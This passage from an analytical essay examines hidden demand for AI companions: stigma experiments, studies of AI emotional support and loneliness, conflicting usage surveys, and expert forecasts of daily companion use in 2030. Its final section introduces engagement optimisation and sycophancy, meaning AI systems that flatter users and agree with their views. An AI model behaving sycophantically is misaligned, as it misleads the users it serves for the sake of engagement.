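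Allcott and colleagues could check this because they asked participants how they were feeling. The bonus raised an index of wellbeing slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not clearly change. The limits raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Participants with limits reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep over their phones, and said that their use was closer to their ideal, but they were not noticeably happier after a few weeks.

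### How far the results carry

The estimates for collective traps come from college students, and The Hamilton Project limits the finding to those who took part. Students live close to one another and socialize partly on these apps, so being left out may hurt them more than it would hurt a 50-year-old whose friends don't use TikTok. The participants in *Digital Addiction* were working-age adults who volunteered through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the first months of the pandemic. They were younger, better educated and more often female than the American population. Adjusting for such differences increased the estimated effect of self-control problems, but no adjustment can correct for whatever makes a person click on the advertisement.

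Self-control problems probably extend to many other products, since they require only a reward now and a drawback later, but their size seems to differ from one setting to another. Delay changed the share of people choosing light films by 37 percentage points in one experiment, while in rental records a film's seriousness made only a few hours' difference. Forecasters have no general figure, such as 31%, that they could apply to a new medium.

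Collective traps arise only when people suffer because others use a product and they don't. This is likely for a messaging app but unlikely for a pornographic film watched alone. An AI companion can keep one person company whether or not anyone else has one, and companions may even show the reverse of a collective trap.

None of these experiments varied how many people would find out what a participant was using, so they can't show how far embarrassment reduces demand. They also studied products that people already used heavily, such as Facebook, whose popularity among Americans no longer needed forecasting by 2020. To separate embarrassment from regret for a product that people mock before trying it, a researcher would have to offer some of them privacy and others limits on their use, then compare how many accepted each offer.

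## Experiments on hidden demand for AI companions

Researchers can also try to estimate how much stigma holds people back from their survey answers, rather than by observing what they do in private. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) attempted this in *Demand for Conversational AI* for five uses of AI: administrative assistance, studying, wellness, friendship and romance. They surveyed 1,989 Americans online and preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting answers. They conclude that the results are consistent with a stigma that pushes stated interest in AI companions below latent demand.

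### Imaginary products with random features

The study is a *conjoint experiment*, in which people judge several imaginary products whose features vary at random. One respondent might see a free study assistant that remembers past conversations, followed by a romantic companion that costs $10 a month and remembers nothing. These two products differ in price and memory as well as purpose, but over thousands of judgements the differences in price and memory average out. A researcher can then compare all the romantic companions with all the study assistants and attribute the difference in interest to their purpose. Since each person judges several products, the result doesn't depend on one group being keener on AI than another.

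The format also gives respondents some cover. Someone who shows interest in a romantic companion can tell herself that she liked its price.

Purpose affected demand the most, with practical uses attracting the most interest and romance the least. Privacy and personalization also affected demand, but the mode of interaction, such as typing or speaking, did not. That is slightly surprising if people fear being caught, since a housemate can overhear a conversation more easily than read one. But the result is an average over five uses, so an effect limited to romance might not show up.

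Making a product free raised interest sharply, but less for companionship than for practical uses. Ash and colleagues take this as a sign that something besides price deters people from using AI companions. Fear of being laughed at by family, for example, could deter them even if the product were free.

Embarrassment may not be the cause, though, because a price cut attracts only people who want a product but not enough to pay the original price. Suppose that 30 people in 100 value an administrative assistant at between $0 and $10 a month, while only 10 value a romantic companion in that range because most of the others wouldn't want one even for free. Cutting the price from $10 to zero would then add 30 assistant users but only 10 companion users, even if nobody were embarrassed. People may also wonder how the company makes money from a free product, which is more worrying when they are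 sharing intimate messages than when they are sharing calendar entries.

### How beliefs about others could measure stigma

Ash and colleagues have better evidence from a second set of answers. They used indirect questioning, as the Chicago researchers did with students, and compared how interested respondents thought other people were with how interested they were themselves. Respondents thought others were more interested, and this gap grew in proportion to how much a use's purpose reduced interest in it.

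The table illustrates the pattern with invented numbers. The "penalty" is the interest that a use loses compared with administrative assistance.

| Use | Own interest | Penalty | Belief about others' interest | Belief minus own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 60% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Studying | 55% | 5 | 57% | 2 |
| Wellness | 45% | 15 | 51% | 6 |
| Friendship | 30% | 30 | 42% | 12 |
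| Romance | 20% | 40 | 36% | 16 |

In every row, the last column is 40% of the penalty. If people know what others really want and are less than frank only about themselves, the last column measures the effect of stigma, which is the same share of the penalty for all five uses. Latent interest in a romantic companion would then be 36% instead of 20%. Romance would still be the least popular use, because the other 60% of its penalty is a lack of interest.

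The theory is easier to refute because it relies on a single number. If it allowed a separate stigma for each use, it could explain any set of gaps, so a good fit would mean little. The proportional pattern also counts against the simplest objection, which is that people overestimate everyone's enthusiasm for everything, as Jung and colleagues found for a wide range of goods and experiences. If that bias alone explained the gaps, the gap should be about as large for administration as for romance.

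However, another mistake would produce exactly the same pattern. Let *a* be interest in administration and *d* the penalty for some other use, so that people's own interest in that use is *a* − *d*. If their beliefs about others are higher than this by 0.4*d*, those beliefs equal

*a* − 0.6*d*

People would also say this if they knew that romance is less popular than administration but underestimated the difference by 40%. They could easily make that mistake without any embarrassment, because someone who has little idea what strangers want will probably guess somewhere in the middle, which is too high for the least popular uses. In the sandwich-board experiment, one sign was 20 percentage points more popular than the other, but students on average guessed a difference of only 13. Those students were predicting what people had agreed to do in person, so hidden wishes can't explain why they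 underestimated the difference, though chance might, since there were so few students.

The least popular use in the study was probably also the most embarrassing, so it is hard to tell whether stigma causes the gap or people are guessing towards the middle. A researcher could test this by adding a use that is unpopular but respectable, such as an AI that catalogues stamps. If stigma causes the gap, people should expect others to be about as uninterested in stamp cataloguing as they are. If people are guessing towards the middle, they should overestimate demand for it too.

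The inference also depends on how respondents interpret a question about other people. A woman who expects others to be as embarrassed as she is might predict what they would *say*. Her prediction would then match her own answer, and the researcher would find no stigma even if it were strong.

A list experiment would provide an independent estimate. With about 2,000 respondents, it would have an 80% chance of detecting underreporting of roughly 11 points, so it should usually detect a gap as large as the 16 points shown for romance in the table.

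None of this shows how many people would use a companion, because the products were hypothetical. The sample was also online, and people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with software than other Americans, which might raise interest in all five uses but seems less likely to change their order. *AI Neutrality, Social Image Concerns, and Uptake of Mental Health Support* (Du and Meng, 2026) describes a planned experiment, with real stakes, on how worries about social image affect people's choice between AI and human emotional support. Participants will then get two weeks of free access to the AI, and a follow-up survey will measure how much they used it. If image-conscious people turn down the AI in the experiment but use it heavily at home, that would be much better evidence of hidden demand than people's beliefs about strangers.

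### What a free companion is worth

*Consumer surplus* is what a product is worth to people minus what they pay for it. Ash and colleagues estimate that the surplus from a free romantic companion turns positive once they add back the value that stigma suppresses. They call this the mirror image of social media's collective trap, in which students use an app that they wish nobody had. People turn down the companion even though they would enjoy it if nobody minded.

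Suppose respondents' answers imply that a free companion is worth −$3 a month on average. Nobody has to use a free product, so a negative average presumably includes people who would rather not have one. If stigma lowers the average answer by $5, the corrected average is $2.

If the stigma is only the discomfort of admitting an interest to a researcher, people who use a companion at home avoid it and get that $2. But if they would still feel $3 of the $5 at home, as shame or fear of discovery, the companion is worth −$1 to them today, and would be worth $2 only if society stopped disapproving of it.

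The calculation also covers only the companion's user. If a man's AI girlfriend makes his wife miserable, her loss doesn't reduce what he would pay. Some of the disapproval that the correction removes may reflect concern for people like her.

### Choosing one listener and getting another

People who have never confided in an AI have to guess how much they would value it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which some of these people tried it. Participants recalled an emotional experience from the past month, rated what they expected from an AI listener and a human one, and chose which they would rather tell. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI or a human for five minutes of text messages, regardless of their choice, and told them which kind of listener they had. The human listeners were other participants,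 who were given the same instructions as the AI to be supportive and empathetic. One experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The combined analysis covered 944 people.

Most participants chose the AI, 70% in the first experiment and 63% in the second. Participants overall expected a human to be more supportive but also much more judgemental. These figures don't show a general preference for machines. At the start of a separate study by the same team, only 25% said they would choose an AI for discussing personal issues, while 82% would choose a human (they could pick both). Shi and colleagues suspect these people were thinking of friends or therapists, whereas the human in the experiments was a stranger. A pollster could therefore get very different figures for AI's appeal depending on which human people have in mind, even if everyone answers honestly.

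Among people who had chosen an AI, those who got one found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI found the conversation no more empathetic or enjoyable, but somewhat more satisfying. The AI's messages to people who had chosen a human scored no lower on an automated rating of empathy, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

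The researchers randomised the listener but not the choice, so this doesn't prove that choosing an AI makes its support better. People who choose an AI may just be the people it suits. Either way, existing users' praise is a poor guide to how everyone else would react, because they chose their companions.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whom they would choose next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one again, whatever they wanted at first. The results look somewhat different when compared with participants' original choices, which can be worked out from the numbers in each group.

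| Listener they got | Had chosen an AI beforehand | Would choose an AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The people who talked to an AI hardly changed their preference overall. Most of the difference comes from people who talked to a human stranger and became more willing to do so again. They had apparently expected too much judgement, because they rated human listeners as much less judgemental after the conversation than before. The comparison is rough, since the later question specified a "human stranger" and concerned a future experience. The assignment wasn't perfectly random either, because the system switched people to the AI if it couldn't find them a human within three minutes.

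After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support well above what they had expected. Those who had wanted a human came to rate it as highly as people who had wanted an AI had rated it at the outset. They were also more likely to want an AI next time than people who had wanted a human and talked to one.

The separate study provides better evidence of a shift towards AI. Working with OpenAI, the researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or whatever they liked. In the personal group, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. The share who would choose an AI also rose in the open-ended group, from 24.9% to 34.4%. It barely changed in the impersonal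 group, from 20.2% to 19.0%, so a month of using ChatGPT wasn't enough by itself to change people's preferences.

The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many missed surveys or daily tasks. Those who found the conversations tiresome were probably more likely to drop out. The study also recorded whom people said they would turn to, which may differ from whom they later confided in.

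### Why untested opinions are weak evidence

The support and judgement people expected from each listener best predicted their choices, and a five-minute conversation changed both expectations. Surveys of people who have never confided in an AI measure such expectations, so even honest answers can become outdated once respondents confide in one.

Suppose a survey finds that 20% of people would discuss a personal problem with an AI, and over the next year half the population happens to have a series of personal conversations with one. If the effect is the same as in the 28-day study, where the personal group's preference for AI rose about 13 points more than the impersonal group's, those conversations would add six or seven points to the 20%. Correcting the survey for embarrassment would not predict this increase, because it comes from preferences that changed after the survey.

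This depends on people trying the product, and those who expect nothing from AI have little reason to. But they don't need to look for a companion to end up with one. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's AI companionship community, which found that people mostly started having emotional conversations unintentionally, while using general-purpose assistants.

A companion can also combine uses that a survey separates. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults with AI partners, one woman said she had chosen a character who was a professor in her field and could give her academic support. She and the character later role-played a pregnancy, including check-ups and shopping for baby clothes. The conjoint experiment treated studying and romance as separate uses, so a respondent could welcome one and refuse the other. A woman who sincerely said she wanted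 only help with her studies might still have ended up using a companion for both.

Trying an AI companion doesn't always lead to lasting use. In a Wheatley Institute survey of young American adults in relationships, 10% to 15% reported ongoing use of AI romantic companions, and another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. Most of those who had tried one weren't regular users. Some may go back, but counting everyone who tries a companion as a future user could overstate demand.

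### Misjudging how a companion would feel

According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people may avoid AI companions because they underestimate how much better they would feel. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after talking to an AI companion, talking to a person, watching online videos or doing nothing. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as another person did, more than the videos did, and more than participants had predicted. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

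De Freitas and colleagues compare this to a known mistake about human conversation. People avoid deep conversations with someone they don't know well because they underestimate how much the other person will care.

A person who makes this mistake about AI would give the same answer on an anonymous form and would still decline a companion if all the stigma disappeared, so she isn't part of latent demand. Her refusal predicts her behaviour well until she gets the experience she lacks. In the conjoint experiment, some of the low interest in romance that isn't due to stigma may therefore be due to mistaken expectations, which can change just as stigma can.

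Other reasons for resistance would remain even after a pleasant trial. The blogger dll2131, in *From Friends to Lovers*, summarises a study in which participants most often objected that AI is "just a machine" and can't genuinely reciprocate. They also mentioned privacy, manipulation and the stigma of needing such a companion. If a chatbot made someone feel less lonely, that would give her no reason to stop wanting to be loved by a being that can love, because wanting this isn't a prediction about her mood.

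Sceptics may also be right about the longer run. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned people in France either to have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days or to carry on as usual. Participants rated the conversations enjoyable, Fortune (2026) reports, but compared with the control group they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more meals alone.

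The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. De Freitas and colleagues studied companions over periods of up to a week, and chats that relieve loneliness for an evening could still replace some dinners with friends over a month. Someone who underestimates that short-term relief might therefore still be right to avoid companions. Enjoyment probably matters more for forecasting demand, since people can more easily notice that they like a conversation than that it has made them slightly lonelier.

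### What users hide, and from whom

The interviews leave little doubt that some users keep their companions secret. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* hated "living a lie" while being honest about everything else. After the relationship ended, the participant partly wished it had never happened, apparently feeling both embarrassment and regret. In *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), heavy users of ChatGPT and of the companion app Replika also described stigma and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

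Surveys suggest that such secrecy is common among users who have a human partner. In the Wheatley Institute's survey, 69% of these users said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner never learn the full extent of their use, according to Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates*. They were evidently more willing to admit the habit to a researcher than to their partner, so a poll can count them. Forecasters who judge demand by what friends and colleagues mention would miss them.

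Their secrecy may have less to do with AI than with fidelity. A man might hide an AI girlfriend from his wife for the same reason he would hide flirtatious messages to a colleague, but if he were single, he might tell his friends about her. The 69% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of all companion users who would deny using one.

Interviews can't supply that estimate either, because they miss people who are unwilling to talk and people who wanted a companion but never got one. Interviewers for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) asked people in AI romances whether society's attitudes had affected their use and whether they would tell people in real life. Such questions can identify users who cut back or keep quiet, but not people whom stigma stopped from starting.

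## Forecasts of AI companion use compared with counts of users

Interviews show that some people hide their AI companions, but forecasters also need to know how many people have one. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published predictions of how many people in the United States will. These predictions are well suited to testing whether scorn biases forecasters, because they include dates, ranges and written reasons, and the first outcomes won't be known until the end of 2027.

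### What a panel of experts predicted

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, the institute's panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. They answer a new set of forecasting questions each month. A sample of the public and a group of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, answer the same questions.

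One question was what proportion of American adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily". Panelists were told that a July 2025 poll had put the figure at 6%.

| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% |

A tenth of the experts expected AI companion use to exceed 60% by 2040. Superforecasters made similar predictions to the experts, while the public's median forecast for 2040 was 20%.

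For 2030, the median expert also saw a one in four chance that the figure would be below 10% and the same chance that it would be above 25%. If the figure is 22%, the headline forecast will have been too low by about a third, but the result will still fall within the range that a typical panelist considered quite likely.

Panelists who gave low forecasts mostly argued that people strongly prefer human company. One wrote that AI companionship would leave most people unsatisfied, and that they might see depending on it as "a kind of failure". That argument contains two predictions. If people find companions unfulfilling, they will stop using them. If people see relying on a companion as a failure, some who would enjoy one will avoid it, and others will use one and deny it. The first prediction is open to doubt because De Freitas and colleagues found that people underestimate how much better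 a companion will make them feel. The second may well be right, and a forecaster would not be wrong to take it into account.

Another panelist reasoned that about a quarter of American adults go to therapy, so AI companionship would level off at about that share. This is a reference class forecast, and its result depends heavily on the comparison chosen. Unlike therapy, a chatbot is often free and available at any hour without an appointment. A more optimistic panelist chose Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Others who gave high forecasts pointed to widespread loneliness, better AI, and assistants built into cars, kitchens and glasses, which could provide company to people who hadn't sought it.

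Panelists with high forecasts expected stigma to fade as companions became part of familiar products, and some with low forecasts expected it to hold use down. So the panel didn't overlook stigma, though it may have misjudged its effect. The written reasons also can't show what caused a forecast, because someone who finds AI companions distasteful might settle on a low number first and then look for respectable arguments. Asking panelists whether they use AI for company would help check for this.

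### How the question will be settled

The institute will take the answer from a nationally representative poll conducted in the year before each date, or run its own survey if there isn't one. Any underreporting will therefore carry over into the result. Suppose 20% of adults use AI for companionship every day in 2030, but one in five of them denies it. The poll will find 16%, and a panelist who correctly predicted the true figure will appear four points too high.

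For the same reason, the question can't reveal hidden demand. If the same share of users hide their use from pollsters out of shame in 2030 as in 2025, forecasters who take the polls at face value will do well on the question.

A differently worded question could also raise the result without any change in behaviour. The poll behind the 6% asked about companionship without defining it, but the institute will accept polls about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. Someone who asks ChatGPT every evening how to cope with her boss might say no to a question about companionship and yes to one about emotional support.

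### Why counts of users range from 4% to 72%

The 6% comes from an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 1,437 adults from a randomly recruited panel, according to Cheddar's *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks*. In the same poll, 16% of all respondents and 25% of those under 30 said they had used AI for companionship at least once. Other surveys have produced very different numbers.

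| Survey | People surveyed | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | US adults | Ever used AI for companionship | 16% |
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | US adults | Use AI for companionship daily | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | US adults | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
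| Elon University, May 2026 | US adult internet users | Any of seven social or emotional uses in six months | 27% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | US teenagers | Use an AI companion daily | 13% |
| Gallup, 2026 | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the February 2026 figures, which come from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. If only 4% of adults ever use a chatbot for companionship, no more than 4% can do so daily, which is less than the 6% that LEAP's panelists started from. Chance can't explain a drop from 16% to 4% in samples this large, and it is hard to believe that three quarters of users stopped in seven months while chatbots were becoming more popular.

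Differences between the questions probably explain much of the gap. Pew listed "emotional support or advice" as a separate use, so people who talk to ChatGPT about their troubles could choose that instead of companionship. Pew also asked only about chatbots, giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples, whereas AP-NORC asked about AI, which may have led some people to think of a smart speaker they chat to while cooking. A person who tried a companion once and disliked it has used AI for companionship, but might not say that she ever does.

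Elon University's 27% is larger mainly because it includes many kinds of use. Of the people counted, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when they felt lonely, and 9% for romantic chat. The last two groups are about 5% and 2% of all adult internet users. Of the "companion users", 45% described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

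The same survey also shows how much answers can depend on the options given. When pollsters asked companion users whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, but only 17% chose something like a friend or confidante when the other options were a tool and a tool with some friendly conversation.

Elon's figures also provide a check on the 6%. Only 36% of its companion users talk to chatbots daily for any purpose, which is just under 10% of adult internet users. Daily use for companionship must be lower, since some of those people use chatbots mostly for other things and discuss their feelings only occasionally. About 4% of adult internet users use a chatbot daily and had discussed their feelings with one in the previous six months. About 3% use one daily and had turned to one when lonely. A figure of 6% is possible, but only under a fairly broad definition of companionship.

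AP-NORC found that 25% of adults under 30 had used AI for companionship, about a third of the share of teenagers who had used an AI companion. Age explains only part of the gap, because the two figures measure different things. A 14-year-old who spends ten minutes insulting an invented character on Character.AI has used an AI companion without necessarily wanting company. The daily figure of 13% is probably a better guide to how many teenagers use companions habitually. Gallup's 33% covers 16 countries and includes people in their early twenties, so it can't show whether American teenagers' use has risen or fallen since 2025.

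Counts of AI companion users differ by a factor of four, but this doesn't have to mean that people are ashamed and admit their use to one pollster and not another, because surveys of ordinary AI use disagree about as much. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of American adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the week before a May 2026 survey. In February, Pew had found that only 49% used chatbots at all and 24% used them daily. Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports that a March poll by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that 8% used AI at least six days a week, a third of Pew's figure for daily use a month earlier.

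### What company records can add

Developers can see what people type, so their records don't depend on what users remember or are willing to admit. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that emotional or psychological needs motivated just under 3% of conversations with its assistant, Claude. Because this is a share of conversations rather than people, it doesn't show that surveys exaggerate how many people use AI this way.

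Suppose that 100 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a week. If 15 of them each talk about their feelings in four conversations, those 60 conversations are 3% of the 2,000 total. A log study would correctly report 3% of conversations, and a survey would correctly report 15% of users.

Claude's users also aren't typical of people who look to AI for company. Only 13% of the companion users in Elon University's survey had used Claude in the previous six months, while 83% had used ChatGPT. And someone who chats about football because she wants company may leave no sign of that in the text.

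Figures from companion apps can mislead in the opposite direction, because large user totals can make use seem more common than it is. In a background note for LEAP's panelists, the institute cited a report that Character.AI had 20 million monthly users. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be only about 7% of the country's roughly 270 million adults. Pew found that 3% of American adults use Character.AI.

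A forecaster can't tell how many people use AI companions from total hours of use alone. If Americans spent a billion hours a year on companion apps, that would average about 36 seconds a day per adult. If 5% of adults accounted for all of those hours, they would average about 12 minutes a day.

### Do forecasters underestimate AI in general?

Forecasters have often underestimated AI even in areas that carry no embarrassment, such as test performance. In 2022, before ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI's progress. By 2025, both groups' forecasts had turned out to be much too low, according to Murphy and colleagues. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives three examples: tests of competition mathematics, knowledge across many academic subjects, and understanding of long texts.

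More recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were about right on two tests of AI ability and fairly close on two more. But the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by the reasons some respondents gave, one likely cause was that they hadn't extended the existing trend.

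LEAP's panelists have also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society since they made their forecasts about companions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that this change took place between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The panelists might therefore forecast more companion use today, even if their feelings about AI friends hadn't changed.

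If 15% turns out to be too low, then, the reason could be a general tendency to underestimate AI instead of scorn.

### Comparing companionship with work

Comparing forecasts for a scorned use and a more respectable one would help to tell these explanations apart. LEAP's experts also predicted what share of American work hours AI would assist, and their median for 2030 was 18%. A fair comparison uses ratios:

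*D* = ln(*C*/15) − ln(*W*/18)

where *C* is the percentage of adults who report daily companionship in 2030 and *W* is the percentage of work hours that AI assists. If *D* is zero, the two forecasts missed by the same proportion. If *D* is positive, the forecast for companionship was too low relative to the one for work.

| Companionship in 2030 | Work hours in 2030 | *D* | What it would suggest |
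|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 27% | 0 | Forecasters underestimated AI use in general |
| 22.5% | 18% | 0.41 | Something specific to companionship, possibly scorn |
| 15% | 27% | −0.41 | Forecasters underestimated work more |

The panelists' starting figures bias the comparison against the scorn hypothesis. The institute told panelists that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in 2024, but a later version of the study behind that figure implied about 4%. The low starting figure may have made their work forecasts too low. For companionship they started from 6%, which is high compared with Pew's survey. Both starting figures make the work forecast more likely to fall short by more than the companionship forecast, so a clearly positive *D* would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis, and a *D* of zero would be weaker evidence against it.

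Using AI for work can also be embarrassing. Rainie and Anderson found that 39% of language model users sometimes feel they are cheating by using chatbots, and 51% feel at least some of the time that they are being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. If forecasters share that attitude, scorn may lower their forecasts of both work and companion use, and comparing the two would then understate its effect.

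Comparing only two uses can't show whether scorn lowers forecasts. Lawmakers might restrict companions, or a popular office program might switch its AI on by default, and either event would change *D* regardless of forecasters' attitudes. It would be better to ask the same panelists about many uses of the same chatbots. Pew already counts several, including medical advice (20% of adults), diet and fitness (20%), news (13%), emotional support (10%) and companionship (4%). The institute could ask panelists to predict each figure for 2030, and ask other people to rate how embarrassing each use would be to admit. If scorn does lower forecasts, they should be furthest below the outcomes for the most embarrassing uses.

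People may underreport those uses in particular, so such a test could miss a real bias. A list experiment or indirect questioning alongside the 2030 survey would help show how much they underreport.

The public's forecasts already provide a little evidence on whether distaste for AI friends lowers forecasts of their use. The public's median for work in 2030 was 10%, just over half of the experts' 18%. Its median for companionship in 2040 was 20%, two thirds of the experts' 30%. If distaste had lowered the public's forecasts, one might expect them to be proportionally further below the experts' on companionship than on work. But the two forecasts are for different years, and the experts may find AI friends just as distasteful.

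### A forecast for 2030

The panel forecast that 15% of American adults in 2030 will tell a pollster they use AI every day for companionship or emotional support. A forecaster can make a separate estimate from the surveys and see whether it is higher. One way is to multiply the share of adults who use chatbots by the share of those users who seek company or support, and then by the share of that group who do so daily.

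Pew's survey found that 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026. Of those users, 20% sought emotional support or advice and 8% sought companionship, so between 20% and 28% did at least one, depending on how many did both. AP-NORC's figure of 16% of all adults would be about a third of chatbot users, so 30% is a reasonable compromise between the surveys.

The third number has to allow for churn, which here includes people who try AI companionship and then stop or use it only occasionally. In the AP-NORC poll, 38% of people who had ever used AI for companionship did so daily (6 of every 16). In Common Sense Media's survey of teenagers, the share was 18% (13 of every 72). Using 30%, a value between the two, gives an estimate for early 2026 of 49% × 30% × 30%, or 4.4% of adults.

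Pew found that the share of adults who don't use chatbots fell from 67% in August 2024 to 51% in February 2026, although Pew changed its question slightly. If that share keeps shrinking by about a quarter every 18 months, 77% of adults will use chatbots by the middle of 2030. The trend in Rainie and Anderson's surveys, where weekly use rose from 52% in early 2025 to 65%, gives a higher figure, about 88%. A low estimate can be based on what non-users expect to do. Only 20% of them told Pew they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next year, and another 12% weren't sure. If all of those people start and nobody else does, use will reach 65%.

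Edelman reports a much faster trend, with the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rising from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. If that share kept doubling about every four months, every American adult would be a near-daily user by the summer of 2027. The rise is a good reason to take the high estimates seriously, but it can't be extrapolated to 2030.

The share of chatbot users who seek company or support should also rise, since people often begin emotional conversations by accident while using an assistant for something else. By 2030 it might reach 42%, the share who already ask for medical advice. A high estimate is 63%, the share of employed chatbot users who use chatbots for work, and a low estimate is 28%, the highest share consistent with Pew's figures for early 2026.

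Daily use could become more or less common among people who seek company from AI. People who start later may be less keen, and 36% of companion users surveyed by Elon University said they wouldn't miss talking to AI about personal matters at all. But 24% said they would miss it a lot, and better memory or more natural speech could turn occasional users into regular ones. The central estimate therefore stays at 30%, with a low estimate of 18% and a high estimate of 38%.

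Several panelists treated young people's use as a preview of everyone's. But only about four million Americans turn 18 each year, so those who do so between early 2026 and the middle of 2030 will make up about 6% or 7% of adults. If 26% of them use AI daily for companionship, double the share of teenagers who did in 2025, and 10% of other adults do, the new adults will raise the national figure by only about one percentage point. People who turn 18 after early 2026 will be a much larger share of adults by 2040, so the argument supports the panel's 2040 forecast of 30% better than its 2030 forecast of 15%.

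All the surveys used here rely on self-reports, so they leave out users who deny using AI companions. Adding those people back would improve an estimate of actual use but worsen a forecast of survey results. Only a change in the denial rate matters for that forecast. If one user in five denies it now and one in ten does in 2030, reported use will rise by an eighth even if actual use stays the same. Ash and colleagues inferred stigma from people's beliefs about others, but their results don't provide a better figure because the products were imaginary and they didn't measure daily use.

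Denial may not fall at all, because disapproval has persisted as use has grown. Yam (2026) reports in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans say chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than say they help. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69% of adults said that AI will weaken bonds between people. Pew found that adults under 30 are the most likely both to use chatbots and to expect AI to harm society. The low estimate therefore assumes that denial stays the same, while the high estimate assumes that it falls from one user in four to one in ten.

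Pew found little sign that stigma keeps people from using chatbots. Only 3% of non-users called fear of others' judgement a major reason for not using them, and 11% called it a minor one, while 60% cited lack of interest as a major reason. These answers concern chatbots in general, and people might worry more about being judged for having an AI girlfriend. People who fear judgement may also be reluctant to say so.

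| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use chatbots | 65% | 77% | 88% |
| Of those, share who seek company or support | 28% | 42% | 63% |
| Of those, share who do so daily | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Result of multiplying these | 3.3% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Added by younger cohorts | 0 | 1 point | 2 points |
| Multiplied to allow for less denial | 1 | 1.125 | 1.2 |
| Adults who report daily use in 2030 | 3% | 12% | 28% |

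The five assumptions are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. If they are independent, and each has an 80% chance of lying between its low and high values, the final figure has about an 80% chance of lying between 6% and 20%. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about which poll the institute will use, so 5% to 25% is safer.

### Whether 15% now looks low

The panel's forecast of 15% is slightly above the central estimate of 12% and well inside the range. The reported figure has perhaps a one-in-three chance of exceeding 15%, so the forecast doesn't look low on this evidence. Adjusting for stigma raises the central estimate by little more than one percentage point, while the assumption about how many chatbot users will seek company or support changes it by several.

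The choice of survey matters even more. A rise from 4.4% in early 2026 to 12% in mid-2030 is growth of about 25% a year. At that rate, AP-NORC's 6% in July 2025 would reach 19% by mid-2030, and the panel's forecast would have been somewhat too low. If the institute used a question about companionship alone, like Pew's, the figure would probably stay below 15% even with rapid growth, because it would start from less than 4%.

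The panel's forecast for the end of 2027 will provide an earlier check. Growing at 25% a year, the AP-NORC figure would reach about 10% by then, the panel's median, while the 4.4% figure would reach less than 7%. A result of 15% or more in a survey that repeated AP-NORC's wording would mean that AI companionship was spreading much faster than 25% a year. That would be a reason to check whether the panel had underestimated the use of AI at work by as much.

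## What users choose when assistants are tuned to please them

Surveys count people who use AI for companionship without separating them by what their assistant is like, but a developer can make the same assistant brisk or affectionate, candid or flattering. *Engagement optimisation* means tuning a product so that people use it more often, use it for longer or approve of it more. It can produce *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to flatter users and agree with what they already think. Few people would say they want to be flattered or manipulated. If people choose products that do this anyway, a forecaster who expects those products to lose customers will be wrong.

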